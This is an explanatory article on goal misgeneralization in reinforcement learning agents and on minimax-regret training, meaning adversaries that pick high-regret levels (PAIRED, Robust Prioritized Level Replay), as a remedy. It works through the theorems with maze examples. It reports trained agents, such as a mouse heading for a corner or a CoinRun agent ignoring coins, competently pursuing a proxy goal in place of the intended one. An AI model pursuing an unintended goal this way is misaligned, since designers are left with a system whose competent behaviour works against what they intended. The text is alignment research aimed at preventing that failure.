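# Minimax-regret training against goal misgeneralization when revealing situations are rare

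## How rare training situations can leave an agent with the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the rewards are correct, is when the agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them as if pursuing a goal the designer never intended. Minimax-regret training, which researchers proposed as a remedy in 2025, has the agent practise most on the situations where its reward falls furthest short of what it could have achieved.

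A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner almost always require the same moves. This makes it very hard to tell which of the two goals the mouse has learned. When the cheese is in the middle of the maze instead, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still finds its way competently past the walls, but it ignores the cheese and ends up in an empty corner. The example comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the main study of minimax-regret training as a remedy.

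### The vocabulary

An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible move in each state of the maze. A reward is a number that the agent receives after a move, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one run, with later rewards counting for less. A level is one fully specified training situation. For the mouse, this is a layout of walls, a starting square and a place for the cheese. A level distribution gives the probability of each level, and it may differ between training and deployment.

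A goal here is just a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each move. The intended goal, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the true goal, is the one the designer wants the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different reward function that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels. Training never rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, which matters only because a policy that heads there collects nearly all the cheese.

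A distinguishing level is one where at least one of the best ways to pursue the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is in the middle of the maze, one of the best ways to pursue the corner is to walk there and stay, which earns nothing on the intended goal. Another is to walk to the corner first and then fetch the cheese. The level can therefore expose a corner-seeking policy, but it won't necessarily do so. The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution is written α (alpha), and most of the trouble comes when α is small.

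### A wrong goal is different from a lost skill

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer knows what to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this a failure of capability generalization. They use "goal misgeneralization" for failures like the mouse's, in which an agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different one.

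Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent "appears to optimize" a goal. The test compares two explanations of the agent's path: either it came from something pursuing one of many possible reward functions, or it came from a "device", a mechanical rule that maps what it sees to an action with no objective. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable. They tried the test on paths in a small grid, which they scripted to be clear cases. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the target's former location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path imitating an agent with no usable skill outside its memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the test is more useful for defining goal misgeneralization than for detecting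 it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without requiring reinforcement learning. It adds the condition that the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little further tuning. The system's behaviour must fit an unintended goal and not the intended one, but the system need not represent any goal internally.

In their best example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know in advance. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the agent's view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of skill. If the partner is replaced with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a bad order, the agent still navigates the obstacles just as well, but it follows the bot and collects penalties.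 It does far worse than a random policy, even though it observes the penalties.

The distinction matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do real damage, while one that has lost its skill mostly does little. Making an agent with the wrong goal more skilled may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

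Goal misspecification is a related problem in which the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it can occur together with goal misgeneralization. The mouse's reward is correctly specified, since it rewards getting the cheese and nothing else, but the training levels give too little information about what happens when the cheese is somewhere else.

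### The demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their main one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, which were varied enough to make the agents good at the game, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

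The agent collects some coins only because they lie in its path, so raw success rates overstate how often it seeks the coin. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A later rerun of the experiment, in *CoinRun* (2023), gives a sense of the size of the effect. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the paper attributes the small gap to better avoidance of monsters and lava.

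Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. With just 2% of such levels, goal generalization was "greatly improved", and higher shares improved it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 2% prevents the failure. The original wording is safer, because higher shares could not have helped further if 2% had removed the problem entirely. Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between zero and 2%, so their experiment could not show how small the share can get before it stops helping, or that a small share of revealing levels is always enough.

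Other results from the same period suggest that the answer depends a good deal on the game:

- Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese always in one corner (the upper right, in their version), and it went to that corner when the cheese moved. They then let the cheese vary within a region around the corner. The mouse generalized better as the region grew, but kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large.
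- Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and there this mild variation was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.
- In a game called Keys and Chests, where only opening chests pays, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with twice as many chests as keys and then reversed the ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

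A small grid game by Shah and colleagues comes closest to the problem of rarity. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but give no points. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In runs of 200 steps, these agents kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Their training included evidence against the goal "gather shields", since they ate some apples and never earned a point for a shield, but there was too little of it to change their behavior. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps saw enough monster-free stretches to behave almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

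None of this shows how common goal misgeneralization is, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for it: a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Whether the agent learns the proxy also depends on what is easy to learn with its network and training algorithm. A proxy often has an advantage because it may rest on simpler features (a direction on the screen rather than the look of a coin) or be achieved more often along the way.

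Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training as a remedy, but they note that somebody has to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. For example, moving the coin works if you already suspect that its position is the problem.

### Why averages hide the failure

Reinforcement learning ordinarily aims to maximize average return over a fixed distribution of levels, an approach called expected-return training. Its standard form is domain randomization, which repeatedly draws a fresh batch of levels from the distribution, lets the agent play them, and updates the policy. The designer can make the distribution as wide as they like, but each level contributes to the objective only in proportion to how often it comes up.

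Regret measures something else. The regret of a policy in a level is the return that the best policy would get there minus the return that this policy gets. In symbols, with *V*(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose that reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. If the cheese is ten moves away, the reward arrives after nine moves of delay, so the best possible return is 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. We can now follow the corner-seeking mouse through three mazes, assuming that the cheese is never on its way to the corner and that the mouse stays in the corner once it arrives.

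| Maze | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeking mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, ten moves away | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, ten moves away | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Cheese walled off, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows how regret differs from a low score. The mouse earns nothing in either the second or the third maze, but it could have done better only in the second.

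Suppose also that the first kind of maze makes up 99% of training and the second kind 1%, so that α is 0.01. The corner-seeking mouse averages a return of about 0.904, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese averages about 0.914, a gap of about 0.009 before rounding. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a run that stops within a hundredth of the best average return can end with the corner-seeking mouse (Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this). Using average regret over the same distribution doesn't help, because the mouse's average regret equals that gap. But if the level distribution can shift towards the mazes where the mouse does worst, its expected regret rises, reaching 0.91 when every maze is of the second kind, a hundred times as large.

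Minimax expected regret takes advantage of this. The objective is to find the policy whose largest expected regret, over all level distributions, is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents with this objective. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved away from the corner. An adversary, the part of the training program that picks levels to maximize the agent's regret, will therefore present those levels. The agent is rewarded on them only for going to the cheese, so the policy has to change until the corner no longer determines where the mouse goes.

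The designer needs a space of levels that includes the revealing ones, a reward that is correct in those levels, and some way of finding where regret is high. The designer does not need to know that the proxy goal is a corner.

### Where the idea came from

Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose "The Theory of Statistical Decision" appeared in 1951. It is a rule for decisions under ignorance, where someone must choose without knowing the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, brought it into reinforcement learning as a way to choose training levels. They observed that existing ways of choosing levels already matched older rules for decisions under ignorance. Drawing levels uniformly at random corresponds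 to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Picking the levels where the agent scores lowest corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks choices only by their worst outcome.

Two small examples in the appendix to Dennis and colleagues' paper show how maximin and maximizing average reward can go wrong. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both of two levels, and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret selects the second policy, because its largest regret is 1 and the first policy's is 100. In the other example, one policy scores 75 in every level and always succeeds, while five others each average 80 under a uniform distribution over levels. Maximizing the average selects one of those five, which gives up the guarantee of success. Dennis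 and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

They called the general approach unsupervised environment design. The developer specifies only what can vary, such as where the walls and the target may go, and an algorithm keeps setting these to create levels that suit the agent's current policy. They wanted to make agents more skilled at solving harder mazes and coping with unfamiliar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether the same approach would also change which goal the agent ends up pursuing.

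## What the theorems show about average return and worst-case regret

The case for minimax-regret training starts with two theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The first shows that when distinguishing levels are rare enough, expected-return training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. The second shows that minimax-regret training cannot stop at such a policy if it reaches the same tolerance. The difference between the two results depends heavily on that shared tolerance, and the theorems don't establish how hard it is to reach.

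### Which levels can reveal the wrong goal

The theory assumes a finite set of levels, Θ (theta), and a policy that can see which level it is in. The mouse sees the whole maze, including the cheese, so it can act differently in every maze. The guarantees weaken when the agent cannot see everything about its level. Every return lies between 0 and 1, as in the earlier mouse example.

The theorems use a constant *C* to define what it means to score badly on the intended goal. A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training in such a level cannot penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy goal perfectly.

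The table sorts five mazes with *C* = 0.9. As before, each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. The cheese is either in the corner or not on the way to it.

| Maze | Largest regret among policies that pursue the corner perfectly | Class at *C* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese in the corner, behind walls the mouse cannot pass | 0 | Non-distinguishing |
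| Cheese elsewhere, ten moves away | 0.91 | Distinguishing |
| Cheese ten moves away, corner out of reach | 0.91 | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, twenty moves away | 0.83 | Neither |

In the third maze, a mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese twenty moves late also pursues the corner perfectly, but it loses only about 0.17. The definition requires only one bad policy, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full label "possibly proxy *C*-distinguishing". In the fourth maze no policy can reach the corner, so all policies tie for best at the proxy goal, including one that stands still. The fifth maze belongs to neither class. The best possible return there is only 0.83, so no policy can lose 0.9, but a corner-seeking mouse still loses all 0.83. With *C* = 0.5 the maze would count as distinguishing, and with *C* = 0 every level belongs to one class or the other.

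The theorems then compare two level distributions. *C*-distinguishing levels have total probability α in training and a larger total probability, β (beta), in deployment. The remaining probability in both distributions goes to non-distinguishing levels, so neither contains in-between mazes like the fifth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the change from training to deployment a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. They care mostly about the case where α is close to 0, which makes the wrong goal hard to detect in training, and β is close to 1, which makes it harmful in deployment.

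### What counts as trained

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model imperfect training by letting it stop at any policy whose score on the objective is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable score. In their model, training does not favor any of these policies over the others.

For expected-return training, the score is the average return over the training distribution. For minimax expected regret, it is the largest expected regret that any level distribution Λ (lambda) over Θ could produce, and lower is better:

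$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where *G*(π; Λ) is the regret of policy π averaged over the levels in Λ. The training distribution does not appear in this formula at all. The adversary may put any probability on any level in Θ, including levels that the training distribution never produces.

Both objectives have a simple relationship to a policy that is best in every level at once. Such a policy exists because the agent can see its level: take a best policy for each level, and follow it whenever that level comes up. This combined policy earns the highest possible average return on every distribution. A policy's average regret on a distribution is therefore the same number as its shortfall in average return:

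$$G(\pi;\Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The result for the corner-seeking mouse therefore holds for every policy, and any advantage of minimax regret must come from taking the maximum over distributions.

### Theorem 1: the wrong goal can pass on average

If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, but in deployment pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than β*C*.

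The proof builds the policy level by level and then checks its score in training and in deployment.

1. In every *C*-distinguishing level, let the policy follow a way of pursuing the proxy goal that loses more than *C*. The definition guarantees that there is one. In every other level, let it follow any optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal. The agent sees its level, so these pieces make up a single policy, and that policy is optimal for the proxy goal everywhere.
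2. In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, since whatever is optimal for the proxy there is optimal for the intended goal too. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most α × 1, which is no more than ε, and the policy counts as trained.
3. In deployment, it still loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It loses more than *C* in each distinguishing level, and these have probability β, so its average loss is more than β*C*.

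The policy makes the same mistakes in both places. Training multiplies them by α, and deployment multiplies them by β.

### Theorem 2: no level can hide a large regret

If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then its average return on the intended goal in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any α and β, as long as the deployment levels belong to Θ.

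1. The combined policy that is best in every level has zero regret in every level. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every level distribution, and the deployment distribution is one of them.
3. Expected regret on a distribution equals the shortfall in average return, so the policy earns at least the best possible average return minus ε.

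The first step needs a single policy that does well on every distribution, because the agent must settle on a policy before the adversary picks the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' printed proof ends by showing only that each distribution has some policy with zero regret on it, but the combined policy they construct in an appendix is the single policy this step needs.

The definitions imply that the largest expected regret over all distributions equals the largest regret in any single level, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it and the adversary can put all its probability on one level. A policy is within ε of the minimax optimum exactly when its regret is at most ε in every level of Θ.

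Seen this way, Theorem 2 is almost immediate. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, α or *C*. The limit on regret applies whatever the cause of poor performance, so it excludes policies that have lost a skill as well as policies with the wrong goal. But the theorem covers only behaviour inside Θ. If every piece of cheese in Θ is yellow, a mouse that looks for yellow things has zero regret everywhere in Θ, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how it behaves when the cheese is white.

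Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, so a policy comes within ε of the best average return on every possible level distribution if and only if it is within ε of the minimax optimum. Any policy with this protection must belong to the minimax set, but, as they acknowledge, other training methods could also find members of the set. Their conclusion that optimizing minimax expected regret is necessary to prevent misgeneralization under all possible shifts is therefore slightly too strong. The converse matters most to a designer who has no idea which levels will appear in deployment, since a designer concerned with one or a few known distributions does not need protection against every shift.

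### The same numbers under both theorems

Suppose the cheese is ten moves from the mouse in every maze, so the best possible return is 0.91. The cheese is away from the corner in one in a thousand training mazes (α = 0.001) and in every deployment maze (β = 1). Training may stop once it is within ε = 0.01 of the optimum, and *C* = 0.9.

Since 0.001 is less than 0.01, Theorem 1 applies. The policy it describes is the mouse that walks to the corner and stays there. In training, this mouse loses 0.91 in one maze out of a thousand, so its average loss is about 0.0009, less than a tenth of the tolerance. In deployment it never gets any cheese and loses 0.91 per maze, slightly more than the theorem's β*C* = 0.9. With this tolerance, the share of revealing mazes could rise to almost 1.1% before the corner-seeking mouse stopped counting as trained.

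Minimax-regret training with the same ε allows a regret of at most 0.01 in any maze. One wasted move, such as bumping into a wall, adds about 0.009 to the mouse's regret, and two add about 0.018. A mouse that always behaves the same way in a given maze can therefore waste one move on the way to the cheese but not two. A mouse that behaves randomly could instead miss the cheese altogether about 1% of the time. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.91 in the revealing mazes, 91 times the limit.

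### What average return does guarantee

Theorem 1 shows that expected-return training can fail when α is at most ε, but it does not cover larger α. A bound for every α follows in one line from the definitions, though it is not one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems.

Write *G*₁ for the policy's average regret on the distinguishing levels in training and *G*₀ for its average regret on the rest. If the policy counts as trained, then

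$$\alpha\,G_1 + (1-\alpha)\,G_0 \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad G_1 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},$$

because *G*₀ cannot be negative. In the worked example, the bound is 0.01/0.001 = 10. No policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of 10 is no constraint at all. The next table keeps ε at 0.01 and changes the share of distinguishing levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels in training (α) | Limit on average regret in those levels, expected-return training | Limit on regret in any level, minimax-regret training |
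|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 (no constraint) | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 (no constraint) | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A policy can reach these limits and still count as trained. At a share of 2%, a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of its visits to revealing mazes loses at most 0.01 of average return, which is within the training tolerance. As α rises, the tolerance gradually leaves less room for pursuing the wrong goal. To bring the limit down to 0.01 at a share of 0.1%, a designer would have to train to within 0.00001 of the best average return.

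Raising α above ε also gives only limited protection, because the limit applies to the average over distinguishing levels and the mistakes may cluster. For example, in a 13-by-13 maze, the size Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in their experiments, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 10% of training mazes. Ignoring walls, if those cases are spread evenly over the other 168 squares, the cheese is on each of them with a probability of about 0.0006. With ε = 0.01, the mouse could ignore the cheese whenever it lies on one of 16 particular squares and still count as trained. If the cheese is always on one of those squares in deployment, the mouse again incurs the full loss. This is the argument from the proof of Theorem 1, applied to part of the distinguishing levels.

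The same kind of mismatch occurs in other parts of machine learning. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model learned from data can have low error on that data and still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because optimizing the policy shifts the distribution of situations. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example from supervised learning where minimizing the worst-case loss selects a model with a worst-case regret of 0.21, although another available model has a worst-case regret of 0.03.

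### The difference comes from approximation

If training were perfect (ε = 0), the average regret over the training distribution would be zero. Because regret cannot be negative, it would have to be zero in every level with positive probability, however rare. A perfectly trained mouse would go to the cheese even if the cheese had been away from the corner in one maze out of a billion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note on the cover page of their *Reinforcement Learning Journal* paper (2025) that even exact maximization permits misgeneralization if training includes no distinguishing levels.

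Expected-return training therefore has the right objective, at least when every level has some chance of appearing. But a policy can come close to the maximum average return and still fall far short on the levels that matter. With perfect training, minimax regret has an advantage only on levels that the training distribution leaves out, because its adversary can still use them. It can have this advantage even when α is above zero, if training includes some distinguishing levels but not others.

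An experiment on image classifiers shows how much depends on imperfect training. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land and trained neural networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network can do well on average by looking at the background, as the mouse does by heading for the corner. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with training that minimizes the loss on whichever group of images has the highest loss.

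Networks trained to convergence with either ordinary or worst-group training classified all the training images correctly, including those in the smallest group, so the worst-group objective had no errors left to correct. The results differed once a strong penalty kept the networks from fitting the training images perfectly. Accuracy on the worst group was then 35.7% on training images and 21.3% on new images with ordinary training, compared with 97.5% and 84.6% with worst-group training. Average accuracy on new images was almost the same, at 95.7% with ordinary training and 96.6% with worst-group training, so the average alone would not have shown the difference.

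This supports the logic of the theorems, but they do not cover generalization from training levels to unseen levels of the same kind, because they measure a policy on the whole level distribution. Ordinary training reached 100% on every group of training images but only 60.0% on the worst group of new images. Domain randomization keeps drawing fresh levels, which should narrow this gap, but the agent still has few examples of rare levels to learn from. The comparison is also imperfect because Sagawa and colleagues had to label the groups beforehand, using their knowledge of the misleading feature, whereas an adversary that searches for high regret does not need those labels.

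### What Theorem 1 leaves out

Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can come within ε of the best average return, and so count as trained, but not that training would find it. The policies within ε also include the mouse that always goes to the cheese, and stranger ones, such as a mouse that goes to the cheese in ordinary mazes and stands still in the rare ones. The theorem gives no reason to think the corner-seeking mouse is a more likely result of training than these.

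When several policies fit the training objective equally well, which one an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to prefer some solutions over others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they model possible misgeneralization, and that actual misgeneralization also depends on these biases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when 2% of levels revealed the difference between getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. Perhaps training came close enough to the optimum for 2% to matter, or perhaps the network learned about coins fairly easily once they affected its reward. We cannot tell which from the theorem, because its tolerance ε describes an idealized training run, and measuring ε for a real run would require knowing the best achievable average return.

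The condition α ≤ ε is therefore a good reason not to treat a high average score as evidence that an agent has learned the right goal, but a poor way to predict when an agent will fail. It also applies to only one proxy at a time. The same training distribution has one value of α for "go to the corner" and another for "follow the left wall", and the designer may not have thought of either proxy.

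Theorem 2 avoids this weakness because it holds for every policy that meets the tolerance. A policy that loses at most 0.01 in every level cannot lose 0.9 in any of them, whatever the network's biases. The biases only affect how hard it is for training to find such a policy.

### Both theorems assume the same ε

Any policy that loses at most ε in every level also loses at most ε on average, under any distribution. The reverse is false. Suppose a mouse follows the best path in all but one of a million equally likely mazes and gets lost in that one. Its average loss is at most one in a million, but its worst-case regret could be 0.91. For a given ε, then, only some of the policies that satisfy the expected-return objective also satisfy the minimax objective, which can be much harder to satisfy. Although the two theorems use the same symbol, the one about minimax-regret training assumes that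 training has achieved something more demanding.

A fairer comparison would give the minimax objective a looser tolerance, but in the worked example this weakens the guarantee surprisingly little. The corner-seeking mouse, which ignores the cheese whenever the cheese is outside the corner, has a worst-case regret of 0.91, so any tolerance below that excludes it. Minimax-regret training could stop at a tolerance of 0.5, fifty times the one allowed for average return, and still could not produce this mouse.

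A tolerance of 0.5 would let in other poor policies, though. One is the mouse that visits the corner first and fetches the cheese twenty moves late, which still behaves partly as if the corner were its goal but has a regret of only 0.17. Another goes to the cheese only half the time. The guarantee also weakens in direct proportion to the agent's regret on its worst level, and in a large space of levels, that may be a maze the agent simply finds difficult. The theorems give no rate at which either kind of training approaches its optimum, so it takes experiments to establish whether minimax-regret training is the better use of a fixed amount of computing.

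### An adversary that falls short

Theorem 2 also assumes a perfect adversary, one that always finds the distribution on which the current policy has the most regret. No real program does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result by treating training as a game between the agent, which tries to make regret small, and the adversary, which tries to make it large. Suppose training ends with a policy π and a level distribution Λ that satisfy two conditions:

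- π has an expected regret on Λ within ε of the smallest that any policy could have there.
- Λ gives π an expected regret within δ (delta) of the largest that any distribution could give it.

Suppose the policy π has regret within ε of the lowest possible on the adversary's distribution Λ, and that this regret is within δ of the highest π could have on any distribution over the level space. The combined policy from the earlier proofs has zero regret on Λ, so π's regret there is at most ε. Its average loss in any deployment within the level space is therefore at most ε + δ. For example, if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the policy loses at most 0.06 on average.

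The theorems also cover a version in which the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary then chooses a distribution within some margin of the worst one for that policy. The bound has the same form, ε plus the adversary's margin.

The extended result can put expected-return training on the same scale if we treat it as a game with an adversary that never changes its distribution. In the worked example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 0.0009 on the fixed training distribution, so ε could be that small. On the worst distribution for this mouse, where every piece of cheese is away from the corner, its regret would be 0.9135. The fixed adversary falls short of that by about 0.9126, which is its δ. Together, ε and δ add up to 0.9135, which equals the mouse's regret in deployment.

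Nearly all the loss comes from the adversary's part of the sum, δ, rather than the agent's part, ε. More training on the same distribution could reduce ε further, but if the policy still sought the corner, δ would stay above 0.9. Minimax-regret training improves on this only to the extent that its adversary finds the mazes where the mouse does badly. If the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese away from the corner, δ is the same as it would be without an adversary.

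## How training programs search for high-regret levels

In practice, there are far too many possible mazes for an adversary to check them all. The best possible return in a maze is also usually unknown, so the training program cannot calculate regret exactly. The algorithms that approximate minimax expected regret differ mainly in how they search for levels and in what they use in place of the unknown best return.

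### PAIRED: a network that builds levels

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, is the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent the designer actually wants, the antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels, and the generator builds those levels. Each round of training has four steps:

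1. The generator builds a maze by placing one object at a time. In the 13-by-13 mazes of the original experiments, it places the agent, then the target, then up to 50 walls.
2. Both agents play the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The program updates all three networks by reinforcement learning. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

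The two agents can also learn from the ordinary reward for reaching the target instead of from regret. Dennis and colleagues found that this taught more complex behaviour, perhaps because an agent's regret depends partly on the other agent's luck, which it cannot observe or control.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. It gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. With the discount used earlier, the gap between their scores is 0.91 when the target is ten moves away and 0.55 when it is sixty moves away. The generator therefore tends to start with simple mazes and build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

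The generator is hard to train. It gets its reward only after it has placed every object, so it has to learn which of some fifty placements affected the reward. It also needs a few solvable mazes at the start. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that moved through the grid square by square, choosing what to put on each. The longest paths its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 with the usual design. They suspect that a random generator of this type produces mostly impossible mazes, which give the generator no regret to learn from. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tries to make PAIRED more reliable, partly by rewarding the generator and the agents for keeping their choices varied.

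### Robust Prioritized Level Replay: a buffer of difficult levels

A simpler approach is to draw levels at random and keep the ones with high regret. An earlier algorithm, Prioritized Level Replay, already stored useful levels in a buffer and returned to them during training. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) changed it in two ways to bring it closer to minimax regret. They scored levels by estimated regret, and they updated the policy only when the agent played a level from the buffer. Their version, Robust Prioritized Level Replay, runs the agent on new levels only to score them.

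The loop below covers this algorithm and ACCEL, which adds the last four lines. The agent practises with replay probability *p*; otherwise, the program looks for new levels.

```
fill the buffer with random levels and score each one
repeat until training ends:
    with probability 1 - p:
        draw a new level from the training distribution
        run the agent on it, without updating the policy
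        score the level and offer it to the buffer
    otherwise:
        pick a level from the buffer, favouring high scores
        run the agent on it and update the policy
        score the level again
        ACCEL only:
            copy the level and make a few random edits
            run the agent on the copy, without updating the policy
            score the copy and offer it to the buffer
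```

When the buffer is full, a new level can replace the level least likely to be replayed, but only if the new level has a higher score.

A level's chance of replay depends partly on its score and partly on how long ago the agent last played it. The second part matters because the policy keeps changing, so old scores go out of date. Jiang and colleagues write it as

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C,$$

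where *P*ₛ favours high scores, *P*꜀ favours levels the agent hasn't played for a while, and ρ (rho) sets the balance. Suppose the buffer holds two levels, which the agent last played 10 and 30 episodes ago. *P*꜀ is then 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If *P*ₛ is 0.8 and 0.2 and ρ is 0.3, the program replays the first level about 64% of the time and the second about 36%.

The buffer can make rare levels more common in training. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. If the program collects 50 such mazes in a buffer of 1,000 and replays all levels equally often, the mouse practises on them 5% of the time, fifty times their natural share. With the earlier training tolerance of 0.01, the limit on the mouse's average regret in those mazes falls from 10 to 0.2.

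But the program has to sample such a maze before it can replay it. A search through 1,000 new mazes has a 63% chance of finding at least one if they make up one in 1,000 mazes, and about a 1% chance if they make up one in 100,000. If the training distribution contains none, the buffer will never contain one.

### Why the agent doesn't learn from new levels

Jiang and colleagues use a theorem to justify running the agent on some levels and discarding the experience. The theorem concerns a game in which one teacher picks a high-regret level with probability *p* and another picks a random level the rest of the time. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the game reaches an equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the smallest possible. With *p* = 0.5, that margin is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The margin disappears if the agent trains only on the high-regret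 levels.

The worst case in the proof is a game with two levels, where every policy has a regret of at least half the maximum reward in at least one of them. Training on random levels then pulls the agent towards a policy that does well on average but has a higher worst-case regret.

The mouse has no such conflict, because it sees the whole maze and can follow the best path in each one. If its average regret over the mixture of random and replayed mazes is at most ε, its average regret on the replayed ones is at most ε/*p*, by the same argument as the earlier limit of ε/α. When half the training is on replayed mazes, that limit is only 2ε. Skipping training on the random mazes therefore matters less for the mouse than the theorem suggests, though it still concentrates learning on the mazes that need it. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues found that skipping training on random tracks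 gave better results on unfamiliar tracks with half as many policy updates.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that worked

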